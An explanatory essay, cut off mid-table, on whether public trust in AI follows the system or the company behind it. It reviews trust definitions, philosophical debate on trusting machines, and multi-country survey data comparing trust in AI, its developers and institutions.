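# Whether public trust in AI follows the system or the company behind it

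## What is being trusted when people say they trust AI?

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to rely on AI systems, and on the organisations behind those systems, when a failure could hurt them. Engineers have written about trust in machines since the 1970s. Psychologists and philosophers have since taken up the subject, and researchers have run studies in more than sixty countries. The results are hard to interpret because "trust" can mean so many things. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the psychological work and conclude that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the situation, rather than being a single attitude.

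Take an ordinary case. A woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure wants to know whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore back. She opens her pharmacy's app and types the question into its chatbot, which runs on a model that the pharmacy rents from an AI company. The chatbot gives a clear reply and she acts on it. She might be trusting any of the following:

- the answer, perhaps because it matches the leaflet in the box;
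- the system, because its earlier answers turned out to be right;
- AI in general, because she thinks computers now know more medicine than she does;
- the developer, the company that built and tested the model;
- the deployer, here the pharmacy, which chose the model, wrote its instructions and could have set it up to favour the pharmacy's own products;
- the regulator, whom she expects to keep dangerous products off the market.

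A user can think an AI developer greedy and still accept its model's answers about drug interactions, or admire the developer and doubt the answers. Research on trust between people gives some reason to expect such splits. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, found no reliable relationship between a person's general trust and their trust in a specific partner. It also cites workplace research in which employees judged a supervisor by ability, integrity and benevolence, but judged the organisation by whether it supported them and treated them fairly. If trust in AI works similarly, people may judge a chatbot and the firm that made it on different evidence.

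### Accepting vulnerability

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them.

Vulnerability separates trust from related concepts such as predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is perfectly predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. People also cooperate without trust when someone else would punish a betrayal. If the woman with the sore back uses the app only because she thinks the law would severely punish a pharmacy for giving dangerous advice, she is mostly trusting the regulator.

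Lee and See extended the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose. Mayer and colleagues had limited their definition to parties that the truster sees as having a will of their own, which fits a company more easily than a chatbot. Here, system trust means willingness to rely on an AI system, or on AI in general, when its failure could cause one harm. Developer trust means the same willingness toward the company that builds the system.

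Mayer and colleagues sort people's reasons for trusting someone into three kinds: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important client. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A party committed to profit at all costs would lack integrity in this sense, however consistently it behaved, unless the truster approved of that principle. The three can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a firm could employ the best engineers in its field and keep every promise in its contracts, yet care about its customers only as revenue.

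Lee and See use a parallel set for automation. Performance, the counterpart of ability, is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process, which they match to integrity, is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose, which they match to benevolence, is why the designers made the system and whether people are using it as intended. For the pharmacy chatbot, performance is how often it gets drug interactions right, process is whether its method suits medical questions, and purpose is whether its makers built it to inform patients or to keep them in the app.

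Judging an AI system's purpose means judging its maker's intentions. Lee and See point out that software has no good will of its own, but because people design it for a reason, it "embodies the intentionality of the designers". A user who wonders what the chatbot is for is wondering what the developer and the pharmacy want. Purpose may matter most at the start. Lee and See describe a study in which operators initially placed a high level of trust in an automatic system because they had read a description of its purpose. Users of a new AI product are in a similar position, since much of what they have to go on is its announcement rather than its record.

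People also infer one ground for trust from another. A user who sees a system perform well may infer that its process is sound, and then that its designer had decent intentions. She may also use what she knows about the designer to judge what the system is probably like. So even in Lee and See's account, which is about machines, judgements of the product and its maker can influence each other.

People readily attribute motives to machines, especially machines that talk. A chatbot that produces "I'm sorry your back hurts" may earn a high score for benevolence from someone who could not name the company that built it. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 2,187 adults in China in the autumn of 2023. Of 19 factors, perceived competence and perceived warmth, meaning good intentions, were the most closely associated with trust.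 But the trust scale measured trust in AI in general, with items such as "I think AI is more trustworthy than humans". The answers don't show whether respondents who found AI warm had in mind polite software, well-meaning makers, or both.

### Trust, trustworthiness and use

Whether people trust a system is a separate question from whether they should. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) describe four stages in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* The first is the system's actual trustworthiness, the qualities that would make trust in it deserved. People then form an impression of those qualities, called perceived trustworthiness. That impression influences trust, the willingness to be vulnerable, which in turn influences behaviour such as following the system's advice.

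Two people can reach opposite views of identical software if one judges it by her own experience and the other by a certification label. Their impressions can also be badly wrong. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The crew trusted the automation more than its capabilities justified, while the operators trusted it too little. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, and on this view more trust is not in itself an improvement.

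The link between trust and use is just as loose. People may trust a system but still do the job themselves because the stakes are high, or use a system they distrust because they are short of time or everyone around them uses it. Everett and colleagues report a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. The number of people who use a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how many trust it, and an even poorer measure of whether it deserves their trust.

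Whether an AI system deserves trust depends partly on its alignment, the degree to which it pursues the goals and keeps to the limits it is meant to. An aligned pharmacy chatbot would try to answer accurately, admit ignorance and stay within its instructions even when nobody was checking, but it could still be wrong because it lacked ability. Alignment is also different from the developer's good intentions. A well-meaning company can accidentally produce a misaligned system, and a system can be aligned with a company whose aims its users would reject.

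Legitimacy concerns the right to decide or to vouch, for instance to declare an AI system safe. In the descriptive sense, a body is legitimate if people accept that it has this right. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it deserves that acceptance. The two can differ, much as trust and trustworthiness can, because the public can accept a body that has done nothing to earn acceptance or ignore one that has earned it.

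### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI, because people can trust only other people and perhaps organisations. If they are right, people who say they trust AI are not trusting the system itself, though they may be trusting the company behind it.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust into five components. The truster is confident that the other party will do something, believes that party is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it isn't done. She could also feel betrayed, and she expects the other party to act out of good will or a sense of obligation. He argues that an AI system can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but not those of betrayal and motive, because it feels nothing for the person who relies on it and cannot bear responsibility for letting her down.

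Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but if he lapsed they would be disappointed, not betrayed, because they never counted on his good will. Ryan thinks people can rely on software only in this way. Buyers on eBay rely on the website and its algorithms, but they trust the company, or the people in it, to deal with fraud and keep the process fair. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy helps its developers and users avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

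Nguyen gives the best answer in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which argues that to trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Someone walking on firm ground doesn't think about the ground. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, she relies on the ground just as much, but she tests each step because she doesn't trust it. Nguyen argues that people trust climbing ropes, online calendars and search engines in the same way. They make these things part of their own thinking and acting, which is why a failure can feel like a betrayal, as a failing memory can.

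Nguyen gives two replies to the objection that trust in a rope is really trust in whoever made it. First, some artefacts, including machine-learning systems, are beyond their makers' ability to understand or control, so the makers' intentions cannot settle how they will behave. Second, a climber with an old rope has to decide whether to trust that particular rope after all the falls it has held, and the manufacturer's good will is irrelevant to that decision.

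Much of the disagreement is about whether only a moral agent can betray someone. Ryan seems right about who can properly be blamed, and Nguyen about how people live with software they have stopped checking. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Nguyen accepts that trust in another person's good will or commitment exists as a separate form of trust. The woman with the sore back could accept the chatbot's answers as unthinkingly as she accepts her calendar's reminders, and separately trust the pharmacy to admit a mistake.

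If Ryan is right, a survey respondent who says "I trust AI" is either predicting that the software will work or indirectly judging the people behind it, and pollsters need separate questions to find out which. If Nguyen is right, the respondent may be describing a habit of using AI without checking it, and may have no opinion of the company. Survey questions about trust may also miss this habit, because a person can tell an interviewer that she distrusts chatbots and still paste their output into her work unread.

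Describing AI as "trustworthy" may slightly change how people answer questions about it. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about driver-assistance technology. The label made no detectable difference to blame, accountability, confidence, perceived competence or intention to use. Answers differed on two of eight acceptance items, with people who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreeing more that the technology cares about their well-being and that it would be easy to learn. The ease-of-use result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and across eight independent items chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The well-being result is stronger (p = 0.003), but the "trustworthy" text had said that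 such AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating what they had just read. At most, the word "trust" makes people think of the machine as slightly more benevolent, and it does not seem to change what they think the machine can do.

### What "follows the company" could mean

The claim that public trust in AI follows the company can mean at least three things:

- Matching levels: as many people trust the system as trust its developer.
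- Matching people: those who trust the developer are the same people who trust the system.
- Carry-over: when people learn something good or bad about the developer, their trust in the system changes too. Researchers call this trust transfer.

An invented example shows how far trust in an AI system can diverge from trust in the company behind it. In each of three towns, interviewers ask 100 people whether they trust a chatbot and whether they trust the company that built it. News then breaks that the company hid bad test results. Nothing else changes before the interviewers ask everyone again.

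| Town | Trust both | System only | Developer only | Neither | System trust, before → after | Developer trust, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 20 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 20 |
| C | 25 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 70 → 50 | 30 → 10 |

In town A, 50 people trust the company and 50 trust the chatbot. Of the 50 who trust the company, 25 trust the chatbot, and so do 25 of the 50 who don't trust the company, so knowing someone's view of the company doesn't help in guessing their view of the chatbot. A pollster who published only the two totals would have reported perfect agreement. When the news breaks, the company loses 30 of its 50 supporters and the chatbot loses none.

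Town B has the same overall figures, but mostly the same people trust both the developer and the system: 45 of the 50 who trust the developer also trust the system, compared with 5 of the 50 who do not trust the developer. Trust still does not carry over from one to the other. This can happen if some people are more trusting than others, a trait that Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. More trusting people would rate both the company and the chatbot well without either opinion affecting the other. This is plausible, since Everett and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.45 in England between people's readiness to trust other people and their readiness to trust automation, with lower figures in Germany and Singapore.

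In Town C, far more people trust the chatbot than trust the company, but the scandal lowers trust in each by 20 points. There is carry-over, then, even though the levels of trust differ. From the levels alone, a pollster might conclude that the public judges the technology on its merits.

Researchers can use any survey with questions about both an AI system and the company behind it to compare how much the public trusts each. To find out whether the same people trust both, they have to ask the same respondents both questions and compare each person's answers. It is harder to test whether a change in trust in the company changes trust in the system, because much else changes between two rounds of interviews. The cleanest test is a vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read descriptions of a company that differ in one detail and then rate the same system.

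## Do people rate AI and the companies that make it differently?

When a survey asks about AI and its developers in matching words, people give the two almost the same marks. Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, surveyed 11,259 adults in autumn 2024. They asked each person to rate three things from 1 ("I do not trust at all") to 7 ("I trust completely"):

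- "the social media giants", with Meta, Alphabet (Google) and X as examples;
- "tech companies developing AI", with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and IBM as examples;
- "AI in general".

The table gives the average scores, ordered by the gap between AI and its developers.

| Country | AI in general | Companies developing AI | Social media giants | AI minus developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 3.37 | 3.21 | 2.86 | +0.16 |
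| Italy | 3.28 | 3.16 | 2.73 | +0.12 |
| Germany | 3.14 | 3.06 | 2.46 | +0.08 |
| South Africa | 4.45 | 4.37 | 3.76 | +0.08 |
| Poland | 3.22 | 3.16 | 2.86 | +0.06 |
| France | 3.19 | 3.15 | 2.74 | +0.04 |
| Ireland | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.45 | +0.04 |
| United States | 3.42 | 3.44 | 3.02 | −0.02 |
| Brazil | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.03 | −0.04 |
| Portugal | 3.79 | 3.84 | 3.32 | −0.05 |
| Japan | 3.81 | 3.93 | 3.45 | −0.12 |
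| Australia | 3.45 | 3.64 | 3.10 | −0.19 |

AI scored higher than its developers in seven countries and lower in five. The largest gap, in Australia, was 0.19 points, which is small compared with the differences between individual Australians. Their answers to both questions had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 1.5. The gaps in Finland, Japan and Australia are small, but probably not due to chance. Outside Brazil and South Africa, the average scores for both AI and its developers were below 4, the middle of the scale.

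Whether AI or its developers score higher may depend more on how respondents were recruited than on national opinion. Cvetkovic and colleagues used two survey firms. AI scored higher than its developers in all six countries where Norstat recruited respondents (Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland). Developers scored higher in five of the six countries where Dynata did, the exception being South Africa. The two firms may attract people with different feelings about large companies. Geography could also explain the pattern, since the Norstat countries are all European. In Portugal, the only European country Dynata covered, developers scored higher by just 0.05 points.

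Respondents rated the social media giants much lower, at 0.35 to 0.69 points below AI and 0.30 to 0.61 points below the companies developing it. Both company questions gave Google as an example, and Meta also builds AI models, so the label must account for part of the difference. "Social media giant" probably reminds people of leaked data and hours lost to scrolling, while "tech company developing AI" may make them think of a useful new tool.

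All the respondents used at least one of ten technologies every day. The list included ChatGPT, image generators, robot vacuum cleaners and smartwatches, so someone who wore a smartwatch but had never used a chatbot qualified. The results may not hold for people who avoid such devices, who could well be warier of AI than of Microsoft.

### What goes with each kind of trust

Similar scores can have different causes. Cvetkovic and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each of five psychological factors is associated with trust, holding constant the other factors, age, gender, economic status and use of AI at work. Relatedness, the feeling that technology brings a person closer to others, predicted trust in both AI and its developers in all twelve countries. A positive attitude to AI also predicted both, except in Ireland, where it predicted trust in AI only. A sense of control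 over one's use of technology mattered in a handful of countries, and feeling competent with it hardly mattered.

Confidence in learning to use AI, by contrast, predicted trust in AI in nine countries but trust in developers in only three (Brazil, Portugal and South Africa). This would make sense if people judge AI and its developers partly on different grounds. A woman who is sure she can learn to use a chatbot may see less risk in relying on it because she expects to catch its mistakes, but that confidence doesn't protect her if the company sells her data.

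The contrast is weaker than a count of nine against three makes it look, because similar results can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. In Australia, one standard deviation more confidence went with 0.12 standard deviations more trust in AI, which was significant, and 0.07 standard deviations more trust in developers, which wasn't. Cvetkovic and colleagues did not test whether those two estimates differ. Still, the estimate was larger for AI in nine of the twelve countries, and considerably larger in some, such as France (0.17 against 0.06) and Germany (0.15 against 0.06).

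In every country, the regressions also explained less of the variation in trust in developers than in trust in AI. Depending on the country, they accounted for 11% to 37% of the variation in trust in developers and 28% to 50% of the variation in trust in AI. The choice of questions is a likely reason. The regressions included how respondents felt about technology and whether they thought AI would benefit society, but nothing about profits, privacy or a company's record. Answers about AI will naturally predict trust in AI better than trust in a company such as Microsoft. Even so, the difference means that some respondents rated AI and its developers differently.

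Cvetkovic and colleagues say their results fit the view that trust in a technology differs from trust in its providers. Their data give that view some support, but almost all of it comes from the regressions rather than the averages.

### Whether the same people trust both

The averages could match in both town A, where a person's view of the company didn't help predict their view of the chatbot, and town B, where mostly the same people trusted both. The correlation between the two answers would distinguish the towns. It is 0 when one answer doesn't help predict the other, and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. Cvetkovic and colleagues don't report the correlation, but they offer their data on request, and anyone with the file could calculate it in minutes.

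The regressions do not show how closely trust in AI and trust in developers are correlated. On average, they explain about 37% of the variation in trust in AI and 25% of the variation in trust in developers. Even if the same factors shaped both answers in exactly the same way, they would produce a correlation of only about 0.3 (the square root of 0.37 × 0.25). The unexplained part of people's answers could push the true correlation close to 1 or below zero. So the twelve-country study does not show whether the people who trust AI are the same people who trust its developers.

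Across country averages, trust in AI correlates with trust in its developers at about 0.98, but it also correlates with trust in the social media giants at about 0.97. Brazilians and South Africans gave fairly high marks to everything on the list, and Germans and the Irish gave low marks to everything. National differences in how generously people score would be enough to produce these correlations, whatever individuals think about the link between a product and its maker.

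In a US survey, people who trusted AI more also tended to trust the AI industry more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.67 between the two trust scores among 1,099 adults, recruited to match the census and surveyed from May to July 2023. The AI score averages people's trust in chatbots, large language models (the technology behind chatbots), robots and game-playing AI. The industry score averages three questions: how far people trust companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions.

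That is a strong relationship by the standards of opinion research, but it allows many exceptions. If 100 Americans were ranked by trust in AI companies and again by trust in AI, about 73 would be in the same half of both rankings and about 27 would be in different halves, assuming the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The split would be 50 and 50 in town A and 90 and 10 in town B, so America in 2023 was about halfway between the two towns.

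Much of the overlap between trust in AI and trust in the AI industry seems to have little to do with companies. Trust in AI correlated at 0.62 with trust in government, almost as strongly as with trust in the industry, even though governments did not build the chatbots. Trust in the industry correlated at 0.68 with trust in government. Some people evidently trust most things, or at least rate most things highly in surveys. The published figures imply that, among people with equal trust in government, the correlation between trust in the industry and trust in AI falls from 0.67 to about 0.43.

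The remaining 0.43 is a better estimate of the specific link between AI and its makers, but still a rough one. The true link could be weaker, because a single question about government is an imperfect measure of a person's general readiness to trust. It could also be stronger, because respondents rated companies and governments in the same set of questions, as "parts" of AI systems, which may have made those two answers more alike. The influence could also run in either direction. People may like ChatGPT because they admire OpenAI, or the reverse.

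### Trusted to work, less trusted to be safe

People also distinguish between what AI can do and whether it is safe, but this is not necessarily a judgement of the companies that make it. The best-known evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, finishing in January 2025. They asked whether people were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or giving them information. This is close to the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer and colleagues described. Overall, 46% were willing, with 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones.

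In all 47 countries, people trusted the technical ability of AI systems more than the systems' safety, security and impact on society. In the terms used earlier, they think better of AI's ability than of its benevolence or integrity. Their doubts might be about the people who make AI rather than AI itself.

The fears that respondents reported make this reading doubtful. Four in five (79%) were concerned about bad outcomes from AI. These included loss of privacy, for which a developer could well be to blame. But they also included job losses, which employers decide on; cyberattacks, which are mostly the work of criminals; misinformation, which anyone can post; and loss of skills and human contact, which can happen even when a company is honest and its product is good. Someone who trusted every AI company could still have most of these worries. Distrust of developers probably explains part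 of the gap between ability and safety, but so do fears about other people.

The American survey found nearly as much doubt about AI developers' competence as about their motives. If the gap were mainly about companies, one would expect people to see developers as highly capable but greedy. Bullock and colleagues asked separately whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether creators can control all current and future versions of an AI, scoring "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The average was 3.19 for the first question and about 3.4 for the second. (The published table has 4.84 for the second, apparently copied by mistake from a question about government, and the industry score of 3.34 implies the lower number.) The second question is only a rough test of competence, because a company could be good at engineering and still be unable to control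 every future version of an AI.

People can also come to think somewhat better of AI's ability without thinking better of its effects on society. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest in a series of surveys run with Bentley University. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at driving a car fell by seven points. The share fell by six points for giving financial advice and by five for giving medical advice. The share who think AI does more harm than good barely changed, from 40% to 39%.

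A proper test would ask the same people how capable a system is, how safe it is, and how much they trust its developer. If distrust of the developer caused the gap between ability and safety ratings, the people who trusted the company least should show the widest gap. Gillespie and colleagues come closest to this test. They report that people in emerging economies trust AI more and are more confident in industry to develop and use it in the public interest. But they compare groups of countries, so their result has the same weakness as the 0.98 correlation.

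### Why polls disagree about which comes out ahead

Other surveys have found much larger gaps between trust in AI and trust in companies than the twelve-country study did, but they differ on which is trusted more. Bullock and colleagues found that people trusted companies less than any AI technology in the survey. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, cites an earlier edition of the firm's annual survey in which trust in the technology sector was 26 points higher than trust in AI. The table compares these results with the others.

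| Survey | AI question | Company question | Which scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cvetkovic and colleagues, 12 countries | "AI in general" | "Tech companies developing AI" | AI in seven countries, companies in five, by at most 0.19 points on a seven-point scale |
| Cvetkovic and colleagues, 12 countries | "AI in general" | "The social media giants" | AI in all twelve, by 0.35 to 0.69 points |
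| Bullock and colleagues, US | "Chatbots" | "Companies" | AI, by 0.33 points on a seven-point scale |
| Bullock and colleagues, US | "Large language models" | "Companies" | AI, by 0.57 points |
| Edelman, several countries | AI | The technology sector | Companies, by 26 percentage points |
| Gallup, US | Whether AI does more good or more harm | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | Either, depending on which answers one counts |

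The wording of the AI question explains part of the disagreement. Americans gave companies nearly the same score in Bullock and colleagues' survey (3.42) and Cvetkovic and colleagues' survey (3.44), but the AI scores differed. "AI in general" got 3.42, while robots got 3.74, chatbots 3.75, large language models 3.99 and game-playing AI 4.15. "AI in general" can cover anything from spam filters to autonomous weapons, while a chess program can hardly hurt anyone. It is odd that large language models scored higher than chatbots, which run on them. Perhaps many people had not heard the term "large language model" in 2023 and chose the middle of the scale, which is 4.

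The scales differed as well. Respondents rated companies on a slider from "not at all" to "very much", but rated the technologies by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I trust chatbots". Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, which would raise the scores for the technologies but not for the companies. The twelve-country study used one scale for everything, so it gives a better comparison of trust in AI and trust in its developers.

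Which companies people have in mind matters just as much. "The technology sector" includes the makers of phones, laptops and smart washing machines, most of which people have used for years without serious problems. People may trust the sector more than AI because its products are more familiar. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of Americans who trust a type of organisation to use AI responsibly minus the share who do not. AI companies scored −14, large tech companies −18 and social media platforms −23, even though several firms belong in all three groups. AI companies also ranked above social media in the twelve-country study.

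How people rate a company may depend on whether they picture an engineer or a chief executive. In October 2025 Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries, and counted anyone who chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale as trusting. By that measure, 87% of people in China trusted AI, as did 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Edelman used the same scale to ask whom people trust to tell the truth about generative AI. Technical experts at companies helping to develop AI scored higher than AI in Germany (47%), Britain (47%) and the United States (43%), while chief executives in general scored lower than AI in all five countries.

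Pollsters often ask about businesses that use AI, not those that build it. In the 2026 Gallup survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Most of those businesses, such as banks, shops and employers, use AI rather than develop it, so the figure is a poor measure of trust in developers. In Britain, trust in AI seems to vary with the industry using it. The pollster YouGov found no sector in which more people trusted AI than distrusted it, though technology came closest.

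The Gallup survey also shows how the answer options can reverse a comparison. Businesses' use of AI got more favourable answers than AI itself, 27% against the 9% of Americans who said AI does more good than harm. But AI also got fewer unfavourable answers, as 39% of the same respondents said it does more harm than good, while most had little or no trust in businesses' use of it. Both results are possible because 52% chose the middle option in the question about harm, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and the question about businesses had no middle option.

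Questions about whether people like a company measure trust even less directly. In 2026, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share who aren't fans at about three in five. But people can dislike a company and still be willing to rely on it, as plenty do when they keep their savings in a bank they dislike.

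Sector ratings can also mix up opinions of the company and the product. In a survey of 2,051 British adults in June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how favourable people felt towards various sectors, and told them to consider the organisations, "their products and services, and their general operations". A person who likes a chatbot but dislikes the company behind it cannot express both views in one answer. YouGov (2025) had earlier asked 5,697 British adults only about "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models". This wording better isolates opinion of developers, but it still measures liking rather than trust.

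Finally, results depend on who answers. In Morning Consult's survey, people earning at least $100,000 a year gave AI companies a net score of +11, while those earning less than $50,000 gave them −22. A sample with too many well-off people could turn a negative score for AI companies into a positive one. This is a risk with online surveys in countries where many people lack internet access. Edelman warns that its samples there tend to be younger, more urban and richer than the population.

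Edelman came close to asking people directly whether their problem was with the technology or the company. It asked those who used AI less than once a month why they didn't use it more. They could choose several reasons, including that they did not trust AI technology and that they worried about what AI companies would do with their data.

| Reason for rarely or never using AI | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
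|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I do not trust AI technology | 16% | 5% | 37% | 34% | 43% |
| I worry about how AI companies will use my data | 24% | 19% | 28% | 28% | 36% |

In Germany, Britain and the United States, more people blamed the technology. In Brazil and China, where most people trust AI, more blamed the companies. The comparison is imperfect because the technology option covers every kind of distrust, while the company option covers only the use of data. Someone who distrusted AI companies only because they seemed reckless had no company option to choose. The group of rare users may also be small in China. Still, some people who avoid AI evidently worry about what its makers will do as well as whether it works.

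Edelman also asked what would make people more enthusiastic about generative AI. In Britain, 61% said that fully trusting the organisations that develop it would, as did 55% in the United States. People said much the same about almost everything else on the list. Fully trusting the regulators got 59% in Britain and 54% in the United States, and more evidence that AI was having a positive impact on the country got 66% and 64%. The answers are therefore weak evidence that trust in developers matters a great deal. People are also poor at predicting what would change their minds, and it is easy to tell a pollster that one would be keener on AI if its makers were more honest.

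Cvetkovic and colleagues recommend that future studies ask about specific companies and use several questions to measure trust. A pollster could, for instance, have the same people rate ChatGPT and OpenAI on the same scale, with separate questions about ability, goodwill and integrity, and have half of them rate the company first. At present, a respondent who gives 4 to both AI and its developers might think both are mediocre, or might equally think the software is excellent but dangerous and the company is clever but dishonest.

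## Why does the answer vary between countries?

Trust in AI varies far more by country than by whether a pollster asks about the technology or its makers. In the twelve-country study, people in each country gave AI and its developers nearly the same score, but both scores were about a point and a half higher in Brazil than in Ireland. Researchers have examined whether the differences between countries come from how people regard their country's institutions, how democratic the country is, or whether the company is foreign.

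### Trusting the people in charge, or wanting to replace them

Confidence in institutions could make people like AI more or less. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, call the two possibilities stewardship and substitution. Under stewardship, people welcome AI because they trust the institutions that will steer it. Under substitution, they welcome it because they distrust the humans it would replace.

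Suppose a city plans to let software decide who gets public housing. Two residents could both tell a pollster that they approve of AI, but for different reasons. One thinks the housing office is honest, so she may expect it to choose decent software and correct any mistakes. Her neighbour is convinced that officials give the best flats to their relatives, and may want the software because it has no relatives to favour.

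Only stewardship ties trust in the system to trust in the organisation behind it. Substitution occurs only if people see the software as independent of that organisation. They may be wrong, since the same officials could choose the software and configure it to favour certain people. Stewardship and substitution can also cancel out, so a pollster who finds no link between confidence in government and opinions of AI cannot conclude that both are absent.

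*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) found signs of substitution in content moderation, the checking of social media posts for harmful material. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* reports that Molina and Sundar told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a moderation system. Each participant read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw a post that the system had flagged or left alone, and learned whether AI, a human or both together had made the decision.

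People who distrusted other people tended to trust the AI moderator's decisions more. They seemed to apply what Molina and Sundar call the positive machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and precise than humans. Experienced users of technology trusted the AI less, because they thought machines miss the nuances of language. Conservatives trusted it more, and the researchers suggest this may be because they distrust mainstream media and social media companies. If so, they were judging the software separately from its owner, since a social media company would normally run the AI moderator too.

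The study is weaker evidence about countries. Molina and Sundar measured distrust rather than creating it, so distrustful people may have differed from the others in some other way that affected the results. They also measured distrust of people in general, not of a government or a company. In the English research mentioned earlier, people who trusted others more also trusted automation more. Substitution may be strongest in jobs where people worry mainly about human bias, such as deciding whether a political post is hateful.

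### Optimism about science, and confidence in institutions

The largest recent test of how institutions relate to opinions of AI uses the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of people's beliefs. Flanders and Nungsari analysed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 countries, interviewed from 2024 onwards. Of those who said AI was either good or bad for humanity, 57% said good. About one respondent in eight had never heard of AI.

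That question does not measure trust. Someone may think AI will be good for humanity because it will help discover medicines, and still refuse to let it access their bank account. Another person may rely on a chatbot every day and expect AI to ruin the world.

Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict each person's opinion of AI from 287 other pieces of information about them. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly distinguished them about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. It was also the only predictor that recurred consistently when they built a separate model for each country.

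Optimism about science does little to explain why countries differ. People in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco were less optimistic about science than people in the other countries, yet 66% of those with an opinion thought AI was good for humanity. The figure was 61% in a group of ten mostly rich and secular countries, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States. The comparison makes the four countries look somewhat more favorable to AI, because more people there had not heard of it and were therefore excluded. But optimism about science also failed to predict opinions of AI within the four. For each of them, a model trained on the other 23 countries did little or no better than guessing.

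People with more confidence in business or social media tended to have a better opinion of AI. But with other answers equal, more confidence in the government than others in the same country had could move the model's prediction towards "bad for humanity", as could confidence in a larger number of political leaders.

The model included many overlapping questions about politics, so the sign for any single answer can flip once the others are taken into account. This makes it uncertain whether the result for business reflects stewardship and the result for government reflects substitution. On a broader index, people who rated their institutions as more competent, honest and fair had better opinions of AI, both in the rich and secular group and in another group of ten countries that includes Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria and Peru. The link was not statistically significant in the group of four, but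 Flanders and Nungsari could not show that it differed between the groups, so the evidence that institutional trust matters only in some places is weak.

They also sorted respondents into eleven types according to their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The type most favourable to AI, at 62%, consisted of secular people with liberal views on private life and below-average confidence in institutions. This looks like substitution, but within that type, people who thought better of institutions also thought better of AI, which looks like stewardship. Differences between the types accounted for less than 1% of the variation in opinions of AI.

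Flanders and Nungsari say they cannot identify either route, because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution. They propose an experiment that would describe the same software to everyone but vary who deploys it, who owns it, who benefits and how humans oversee it. In the housing example, researchers would tell some residents that the housing office would run the software and others that an outside body would.

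### Democracy and trust in AI

People in less democratic countries report more trust in AI. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) compared national averages from Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey with a 0-to-10 democracy index. The table shows how much lower a country's average tends to be when its democracy score is five points higher, roughly the difference between a hybrid regime and a full democracy.

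| Outcome | No adjustment | Adjusted for income, education, age and sex | Also adjusted for AI literacy |
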